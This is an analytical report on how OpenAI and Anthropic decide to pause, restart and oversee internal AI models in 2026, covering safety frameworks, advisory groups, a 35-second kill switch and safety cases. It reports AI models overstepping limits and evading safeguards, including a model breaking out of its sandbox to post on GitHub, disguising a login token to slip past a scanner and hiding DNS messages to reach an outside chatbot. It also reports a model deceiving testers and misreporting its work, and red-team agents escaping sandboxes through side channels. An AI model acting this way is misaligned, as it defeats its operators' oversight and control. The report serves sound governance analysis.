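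The High threshold mainly governs deployment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches this threshold, and suitable security while developing it. The Critical threshold also governs development, so it applies even to a model that OpenAI never intends to release. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards a Critical model needs, its rules require it to halt further development.

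Two provisions of the framework deal directly with internal use. The first applies the framework to any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including "significant agents deployed only internally". The second requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High hacking capability. OpenAI gives no number for "large-scale", so it is unclear whether a pilot with 200 engineers would count.

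The rules are lighter for self-improvement, the ability that matters most for automated research. A model reaches High when, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The only specific guideline at that level is to have strong security, which protects the model from theft but does little about what the model might do to training code. The general rule about safeguards before deployment still applies, and OpenAI lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a potential response if the model can also carry out long harmful tasks without direction. But the framework has no guideline like the one for hacking that covers a research agent used across the company.

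OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is very high. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by helping OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example) for several months. Anthropic's comparable threshold requires only a doubling of the rate of progress. The two companies measure progress differently, but a company close to Anthropic's threshold would probably still be far from OpenAI's.

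### The Safety Advisory Group and the board

If Heron belonged to OpenAI, staff would run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, would then judge whether Heron had crossed a threshold or needed deeper testing. If it had crossed one, staff would write a Safeguards Report on how Heron could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards worked. The group could recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The chief executive or a delegate would decide, and could accept whatever risk remained.

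The group itself decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, so it can start a review that colleagues would rather skip. However, OpenAI says its leadership can make decisions without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". This prevents the group from blocking a useful model indefinitely if it is slow or divided. But it also means the chief executive could give staff access to a model before the group has finished its work, which weakens the group's right to require a review.

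Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one year at a time, and its chair, who has the final word within the group. OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the members as "internal safety leaders", but the framework does not reserve any seats for safety staff. Leadership could decline to reappoint a member who often recommended delay, and would not have to give a reason.

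The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, so it can block a model. Its Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, ask for reports and review decisions. The board needs to learn of a decision before it can reverse it. Employees can help a little with this, because they may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

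The framework does not give anyone the authority to stop an agent. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, staff can ask the advisory group to consider a report urgently, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. This would get advice to leadership sooner, but an analyst who sees an agent take a password on a Saturday night would still need someone else's permission to halt it. The framework also does not set out how a stopped model returns to use. That decision presumably falls to the chief executive, who makes all final decisions under the framework.

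### What OpenAI has added since Astra

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, after Astra had come near the Critical threshold for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also said a new version was in preparation. Two weeks after Constantin's article, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach the threshold. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by then, or by mid-November.

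Astra's designation made the rule about halting development matter. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI can argue that it had specified them, as the framework requires. But a post about one model is a weaker basis for the next model than a general standard. The advisory group also reviews changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, while a company can publish a blog post with whatever approval it chooses.

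OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which explains how the company complies with new laws. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks, including internal practices that go beyond the law.

Some of the new internal rules first appeared as guidelines. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that staff should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are under control. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a rule would affect decisions to resume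 runs as well as to approve them, because "continuing" a run includes restarting one that staff have paused.

On 18 November, OpenAI said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Staff therefore cannot start using a new model just because nobody has objected, which is an improvement on a framework that requires a review only for the models it covers. The move to internal use matters a great deal because employees may then give the model more access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's internal infrastructure.

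The post is less firm about who checks the result. Decisions to advance a model "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which permits a review but does not require one. The board's committee oversees these decisions. Read charitably, the advisory group must still examine every model that the Preparedness Framework covers, and "may" applies only to other models. But the wording could also let the people running a stage review choose whether to tell the group about it. The rewritten framework could settle this by listing the decisions that must go to the group.

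OpenAI has also built a better off switch, Control Room, which can stop further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. According to OpenAI, it is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not have to build their own shutdown controls. The 1,000 agents in the earlier example would take 3,500 more actions in those 35 seconds, and 180,000 in the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives responders to dismiss a serious alert. Most of the delay therefore comes from people deciding whether to use the switch.

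That 30-minute rule gives on-call staff something close to stop authority, but only for likely breaches of a critical security boundary. A researcher who thinks an agent is subtly weakening an experiment would have no such alert to rely on.

### How Anthropic approves its own internal use

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) depends mainly on risk reports. Subject experts inside the company write each report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop and deploy models.

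The officer may have a veto, if the policy requires both of them to approve. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree, or who appoints the officer. An officer who reported to the chief executive and could be dismissed by the chief executive at any time would find it difficult to keep refusing.

Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, usually hear of the decision afterwards. They receive the report together with the internal feedback, which makes it harder for a manager to hide criticism from them. Both must approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The extra approval makes sense because a company under competitive pressure will find this argument tempting.

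Many Anthropic employees can advise on internal use. At least 200 must receive the full risk report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Before July, the policy promised the full version to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but some safety researchers may now comment on a risk assessment without seeing all the evidence.

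Version 3.4 does not require a safety review before staff use a new model. Anthropic adopted the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview as a practice and promised to repeat it. This is valuable, but the company could drop the practice without changing the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. These might include giving a model to staff, though Anthropic does not say so explicitly.

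The policy is more precise about when Anthropic must publicly disclose an internal model. A risk report must cover the model if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. This always includes a model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it determines between reports that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

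Both duties allow the company to use the model first and explain later. The next risk report must also discuss how Anthropic decided to use such a model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Since a report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier, a decision made just after one report's cut-off date might go unexplained for about seven months, and by then the model may have written much of the code for its successor. Staff still have a reason to keep good records, because they know they will have to defend the decision in public.

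### The changed pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a firmer promise. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Because the promise covered training, it also applied to models that Anthropic never sold.

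Under Version 3, the main commitments to delay depend on competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary to do so. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

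Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on the whole industry. If a careful company pauses alone, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast the industry moves, and the careful company loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, but it is weaker for internal use than for public release, because a model could corrupt its successor or steal passwords inside Anthropic whether or not a rival has a similar model. A company can also keep a model away from its training code for a few weeks without ceasing to compete.

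The conditions are also hard to apply. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" about what its rivals are building, which they have every reason to hide. A delay can also end for reasons unrelated to safety, because the commitment for a company in the lead lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In terms of the five grades, a competitor's progress could determine when a model resumes.

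Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it may also pause in other circumstances, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This wording lets the company's leaders be cautious but gives safety staff nothing to invoke if the leaders prefer to continue.

These commitments to delay do not apply if the threshold for automated AI research is judged not to have been crossed. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if the rate of AI progress has doubled, AI plausibly caused much of the increase, and continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration. METR's November estimate is close to a doubling.

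OpenAI has a competitor clause too. If another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it confirms the facts, announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other company. A public release triggers this clause, so outsiders can check it more easily than Anthropic's commitments, which depend on the company's private beliefs about unreleased models.

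Anthropic recommends stricter rules for the whole industry. It thinks that once AI can automate research, a company will probably need an internal usage policy with controls that even its chief executive cannot get round. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone. At that stage, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models. This would help safety staff discover that an executive had misused a model, but would not necessarily let them prevent the misuse.

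### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos Preview to staff on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect the same day, and Anthropic published a risk report that did not cover the model. Under version 3.0, a risk report had to cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic determined could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

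Critics thought that Mythos Preview clearly met this test. Anthropic had just held its first review before internal use, and adding that step would make little sense for a model that could not pose significant new risks.

However, the rule depended on what Anthropic had determined, so a suspicion was not enough. Someone who had read only the review's reassuring conclusion on 24 February could honestly have doubted that the risks were significantly greater.

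Some critics wondered whether Anthropic had timed the launch to keep the model out of the report. The dates are weak evidence for this. Waiting until 25 February would have served that aim better, because the model would then clearly have come into use after the report, whereas a launch on the same day leaves the order of events in doubt.

The other complaint is that Anthropic published its discussion of the model's risks after 42 days, when the policy seemed to allow only 30. Under the current version of the policy, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model's risks are significantly greater. If it made that determination on 24 February, the discussion was due on 26 March and was 12 days late. If it made the determination on or after 8 March, the discussion was on time.

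Anthropic does not appear to have answered these critics directly or published the date of its determination. Its closest reply was its statement in April that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first gave staff early versions of the model. This is a reasonable defence for the model's recklessness. It is less convincing for automated research, the other risk that the current rule names, because Anthropic had already seen the jump in ability during training.

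The critics' reading of the rule's purpose is probably better, but the wording makes a breach almost impossible to prove because the company that wants to use the model also decides whether and when the model's risks become significant. Starting the reporting period on the day staff first use a model would remove most of the ambiguity, but it would also require reports on some models that turn out to be harmless.

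In May, Anthropic also changed the policy's approach to reports on individual models. In July, it allowed risk reports to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Under that rule, a report published on 24 February could have used a cut-off date of 25 January and left out Mythos Preview without dispute. The separate 30-day duty would still have applied, so once Anthropic had determined that the risks were significantly greater, it could not have waited until the next risk report to disclose the model.

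### Google DeepMind and Meta

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had both, although the count used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company mitigates it. Some levels concern misuse, others machine learning research, and others misalignment. Together they cover the main dangers of an internal research agent, including harm that no human intended.

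Meta's framework covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and its thresholds depend on whether a model would uniquely enable specific threats in these areas. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta will stop development. This rule applies before release, but an agent that quietly damaged the training data for Meta's next model would not reach the threshold unless it could also uniquely enable one of those threats.

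A condition for halting amounts to stop authority only if someone is responsible for declaring that a model has met it. The table compares the four companies' rules, with a dash where the threshold rules quoted by METR don't settle a point.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What triggers the duty | May staff use a model if nobody objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Board of directors | A plausible chance of crossing a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers | No, under the November post, which requires a safety review to advance. The 2025 framework requires one only for covered models |
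| Anthropic | Experts who write the risk report, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy names nobody, but the board and trust must approve if marginal risk is a major part of the case | Risks from an internal model that significantly exceed those already analysed | Apparently yes under the policy, though Anthropic has promised reviews before use |
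| Google DeepMind | — | — | — | A Critical Capability Level for misuse, machine learning research or misalignment | — |
| Meta | — | — | — | A risk threshold for hacking or for chemical and biological weapons | — |

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has a central part in the final decision, and the people who study the model mainly advise. In Apollo's design, by contrast, an oversight board with outside members would approve each use. Most companies make difficult decisions the way OpenAI and Anthropic do, which makes it clear who is responsible. The drawback is that the chief executive also answers for the company's speed and revenue.

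### What companies said in 2025

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked some of them about internal deployment. The answers are self-reported, and Meta is not among the companies listed.

The July edition has answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no formal risk management requirements for broad internal deployment, though it kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. Zhipu reported formal requirements that were less strict than those for public release. It also ticked every safeguard listed, including live monitoring and analysis of all internal interactions. A ticked box is weak evidence because it doesn't show how much a monitor catches or what happens after an alert.

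OpenAI answered by repeating a passage from its framework, which said that models at the Critical level would need safeguards during development, that OpenAI had no such models, and that it expected to update the framework before it had any. The answer left out two provisions that already covered internal use, one on significant internal agents and one on large-scale deployment of models with a High hacking capability. Either OpenAI did not consider these testing requirements, or the person who filled in the form chose the most familiar paragraph.

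By the late 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute also had answers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Zhipu had become Z.ai. One company said outside testers finished their work before broad internal deployment, another said they finished afterwards, and a third said only the tests for scheming, hacking and awareness of being tested were done before it. One company still had no formal requirements for internal deployment, while another said it put equal effort into managing internal and external risks.

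Two companies in the later edition gave access to helpful-only models only to staff with a research need, and only for a limited time. None chose live monitoring or analysis of all internal interactions from the list of options. OpenAI referred back to its answer about Critical models, and another company replied that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use.

OpenAI's answer is now out of date because Astra has reached the Critical level and, according to the November post, the company monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Anthropic's first review before internal use also came after the survey. These are large changes for one year, and most concern testing and monitoring. The survey questions on internal deployment did not cover who could stop a model or allow it to resume, and under the companies' written policies, senior management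 still largely makes both decisions.

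## How the pauses of 2026 were made and lifted

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their own work in 2026, and these pauses are the best available evidence of how their rules work in practice. The companies wrote only that "we" paused the work, and no published account establishes whether safety staff, security staff or executives made the decision in any of these cases.

| What stopped | What went on | How long | Condition for resuming |
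|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of OpenAI's model for very long tasks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, but over some weeks before 20 July | New tests, training and monitoring |
| OpenAI's Astra work that fell short of new security rules, from 7 August | Astra training and tests that met the rules | Different for each job | Moving the job to a more secure system |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Other research | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
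| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Outside tests of the hacking ability of Anthropic's unreleased models | Most other work, as far as is known | About a month | Sealed test systems and live monitoring |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Most other work, as far as is known | Several weeks, longer for some | For those still paused on 31 August, a manual review or an updated classifier |
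| Training, tests and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools, from 20 September | Public releases and security testing | 11 days | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and training without internet access |

### The model OpenAI withdrew from staff

OpenAI's model for very long tasks had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. But it was also persistent enough to get round restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

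OpenAI gave two examples. In one, staff told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, but the experiment's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted the results there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In the other, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running.

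OpenAI has not disclosed when it withdrew the model or how long staff went without it. Before restoring access, the company replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. That may have been minor if nobody else was using the machine, but the command failed only because it timed out.

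The new monitor can pause a session by itself. The employee who started the session then decides whether it continues. This resolves false alarms quickly, but that employee is also the person who most wants the task finished.

### OpenAI's halts in July and August

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

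On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. It later required its strictest security for all Astra work, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting for staff to move them to systems that met that standard. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so this is the clearest case of a company limiting a model because of what it might be able to do. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

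OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, so safety staff could probably study Astra before some of their colleagues had access. Apollo's design would have given them the same head start.

The two-week halt to reinforcement learning covered the latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. If that hold began on 20 July, when the company found evidence of its agents' role in the attack, it lasted 39 days. Smaller runs continued, partly so that OpenAI could collect evidence of good model behavior before starting the large run. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it announced the restart on 1 September.

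These halts interrupted training more than they interrupted employees' use of AI. OpenAI said that by mid-August its median researcher was using coding agents every day, with inference costing more than $600 a day. The company has not said which models these agents ran on, so some researchers may have switched to older ones.

In August, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported. Glaese was involved enough to describe the halt in public, but it is unclear whether she ordered it, asked for it or only helped carry it out.

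### Anthropic's halts

According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems*, OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test sessions. Anthropic found the three break-ins by Claude models in that review, the earliest from April. A misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that helped run the tests, had left the test systems connected to the internet, while the prompts told the models they were in a closed sandbox. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had halted all such tests.

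Anthropic explained the next steps on 31 August. Internal tests of hacking ability had stopped only briefly, but higher-risk reinforcement learning environments had been off for several weeks, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Anthropic had built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or leave a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

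Outside testers had to meet new conditions too. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked them to keep test systems offline by default, check the configuration before every test, define which actions the model may take, and monitor it live.

Neither company announcement is reported to have limited Anthropic staff's ordinary use of Claude. In August, while the outside tests were on hold, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic was right to stop tests that had let its models attack strangers. But this part of the halt interrupted safety work, because outsiders lost a month in which they could have tested unreleased models. It is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would take a useful research agent away from its researchers. The weeks without some training environments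 are better evidence, because they affected the next model's development.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's next halt followed a delay in stopping a single training run. On 20 September, a model in training got a message to an outside chatbot by hiding it in requests to the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitors caught this quickly and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI later said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

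OpenAI had adopted its 30-minute rule for serious alerts a month earlier. But it had written only that its safety, security and research teams were "expected to pause" the activity, without specifying which team should do it. The delay may have happened because each team assumed that the software or another team would act, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The rule also may not have applied, if the alert had a lower priority.

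The company then halted more than the one run, stopping training, tests and internal use of its most capable models when they involved tools. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that internal use and reinforcement learning both resumed on 1 October, so researchers had gone without these models in at least some of their work. Singh dates the breach to 2 September, but The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September, which fits OpenAI's own count of 11 days.

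During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, and used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. In one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through small differences in how quickly a shared processor retrieved data, without any network connection or shared file. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found and cut frontier training off from the live internet. Models in training now practise on stored copies of web pages.

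OpenAI made these substantial changes in 11 days, but it concluded only that it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A capable model might still find a route that is harder to exploit.

OpenAI also appears to have decided by itself to resume training. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found flaws in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

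### GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company

On 28 September, with the halt still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, but it is not known whether Jain made or recommended it.

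The decision kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether staff could still use the model or whether the company kept training it. If the model was among the company's most capable, the September halt would have kept staff from using it with tools until 1 October. After that, OpenAI could have let its researchers use it again without breaking any public promise.

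Jain suggested that OpenAI holds models to a lower standard for internal use than for release. Jain said the company wants development to be safe internally too, but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports. A lower standard makes sense for safety research, because staff cannot study a model's deception without running the model. It is harder to justify for everyday research work, because a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did could do more damage with access to training code than in most customers' hands.

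A company can also halt internal use while still releasing models. In the week of 21 September, while work on its most capable models was on hold, OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Safety staff who could block only public releases would have had no say over the September halt. To withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra completely, they would also need the power to remove it from colleagues' accounts, end its training, and keep its outputs out of the next model's training data.

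### Control Room and the right to give the order

OpenAI announced Control Room, its new off switch for research jobs, on 9 November. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it a unique number. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When Control Room receives an order to stop the job, it marks the job as terminated, and the software refuses further requests from it. The software briefly stores recent permissions to avoid overloading the system, so stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*).

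If Control Room breaks down or someone attacks it, the software refuses every request until the service is back. By mid-November this applied to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

Control Room cuts off a job's access to the model but may leave the rest of the job running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If an agent has already started an ordinary program that copies files to another server, the copying could continue. Control Room covers research jobs, and OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it serves to customers. It is unclear which would apply to an employee's everyday session with Codex.

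OpenAI has not published which employees may use the switch to stop another team's job without a manager's consent. CIOL reports that a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitor that watches frontier training is itself an AI model and can send the order directly. OpenAI has described the monitor's power to stop a run more clearly than any safety employee's.

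It is just as unclear who can restart a job. If a researcher can start the same work again under a new job number, a stop ordered by safety staff might last only a few minutes. Safety staff would have much more control if a restart required the consent of whoever ordered the stop.

In September, staff could end the run by hand, and uncertainty about whether they should seems to have caused at least part of the delay. Control Room would have prevented that part of the delay if the monitor had ordered the stop itself. If a person had to give the order, the uncertainty could have lasted just as long, although the shutdown itself would then have been very fast.

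OpenAI has not reported how often it has used Control Room or how many of the stops were mistakes. It has already turned off alerts for internal Codex use because of false alarms, and it might be tempted to turn off automatic stops too if they often interrupted expensive training.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

In late September, OpenAI described safety cases for frontier training as an aspiration. By November, it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The requirement covers tests and data processing as well as reinforcement learning, so it is broader than the September proposal.

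Suppose a team wants to continue training Heron, the invented coding agent. In its safety case, the team might claim that Heron cannot reach the internet, and support this with tests of every network connection. It might also use the results of staged escapes to argue that monitors would catch Heron if it got out anyway. If Heron sent a message to an outside chatbot, the claim about the internet would be false. The team would have to repair the network, test it again and revise the safety case before training could continue.

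A paused run tends to resume once people stop worrying about it, unless a rule requires someone to say what has changed and give evidence for it. In August, OpenAI similarly checked each paused job before letting it resume, but staff had to write many of the standards during the halt. Writing a safety case in advance would let staff work out, before they are under pressure to restart a run, which failure should stop it.

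How much this helps safety staff depends on who approves the safety cases, which OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed. The rule gives safety staff something close to a veto over training if they must approve the cases, but it mainly produces records if research managers approve their own teams' cases. Researchers may start many jobs in a day, so one safety case will probably cover many of them, and a team in a hurry could apply an old case to a new model with wider permissions. It is also unclear whether Control Room blocks jobs that have no approved case or the company relies on staff to follow the rule.

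### Did safety concerns stop the work?

On one reading of these events, safety concerns can now halt valuable work at a frontier company. If the hold on OpenAI's largest run began on 20 July, the company stopped some or all of its frontier reinforcement learning for at least 50 of the 73 days between then and 1 October. It said its security work over the summer had come at "great cost" and had delayed frontier research. It also gave up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a day before its annual developer conference.

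OpenAI also became quicker to stop. In July, it halted work across its research systems only after agents had broken into another company, but in September it stopped after one model made contact with an outside chatbot. OpenAI imposed the Astra limits before any known harm by that model, though it might have been less cautious without the Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier.

A sceptic could say that the halts came after harm, and only when executives wanted them. The timing mostly supports the first claim. OpenAI had let its hacking tests continue despite the warnings in May and June. Anthropic took about three months to find its April break-in. Even the withdrawal of the long-running model followed an unwanted public post, though the post did little damage.

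The claim about executives has less evidence behind it. OpenAI's written rules give the chief executive the final decision on matters the framework covers, and the decision to halt most frontier training would probably go to the top of any company. But safety staff may have asked for these halts and got them within the hour. If so, they had a lot of influence, even if they lacked the authority to act alone.

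The halts show that both companies will interrupt expensive work after a serious incident, but not that safety staff could have forced an interruption that executives opposed. The known cases also do not give a fair picture of how often safety staff stop work. OpenAI could hardly have kept its response to the July attack secret, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. If an analyst stopped a suspicious training run that affected nobody outside the company, the public would probably never hear of it.

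A dated record of each halt would help settle the matter. It would need to include who first asked for the halt, who approved it, how long that took, and whether any safety staff objected to the restart. OpenAI could publish some of this without revealing research secrets, since Control Room already records the jobs it terminates. If safety staff had stopped dozens of jobs on their own authority and managers had reversed almost none of those decisions, that would be strong evidence for the favourable reading.

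Refused requests would be even more informative. A company may readily grant a pause that its executives already want, so a list of granted requests could make safety staff look more powerful than they are. If safety staff had asked OpenAI to stop the hacking tests in June and managers had refused, the later halts would look much more like a response to the public attack. There is no public evidence that they asked. The on-call staff who advised letting the test continue may have misjudged the danger, in which case more authority would not have helped them.

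## Whether safety staff can refuse their employer

A safety team may have the authority to stop a model but be afraid to use that authority because of what could happen to members who object. The team's independence depends on who its members report to, who sets their pay and the team's budget, who can dissolve the team, and who members can tell if a manager overrules them.

Suppose the analyst who saw an agent copy a password on a Saturday night now has the authority to stop it. She does, but the alarm is false and a research team loses two days of work. If the head of research decides her bonus, she will probably hesitate next time. With the same written powers, she is more likely to act again if her manager has no stake in the agent's work and the company expects some false alarms. A manager can also weaken a safety team without reversing its decisions, by leaving vacancies unfilled or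 moving its best people elsewhere.

### Can employees hold a real veto?

There is a simple argument that employees cannot hold a real veto over work their company depends on. The company needs its best model for research, so keeping that model from staff is expensive. The executives who answer for that expense also control the careers of the people who refuse. Safety staff know this, so they refuse only when it would cost the company little, which is when a veto matters least.

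How much a refusal would hurt the company varies a great deal, however. Most executives could accept holding Heron back for ten days of tests. Withdrawing Heron for good when the next model's schedule depends on it would be much harder to accept, and the argument is strongest in that case. Executives also do not always want to go ahead. OpenAI's leaders accepted weeks of delay in 2026, and a leader who expects to be tempted later may want someone else to have the power to refuse.

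A company has real but limited control over its safety staff's careers, since good safety researchers can find work at a rival and a public resignation embarrasses the company. Employees acting together can be very powerful. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back, but they were defending their chief executive, and many of them had shares whose value probably depended on him. A safety team asking for a delay could not count on the same support from colleagues.

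Owning shares gives safety staff a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI recently bought back shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, and its stock-market listing could value it at up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). An employee with $3 million in shares at the buyback price would gain about $520,000 at the $1 trillion valuation, ignoring tax and any new shares. Shelving the company's main model might affect that gain, though ten days of tests hardly would.

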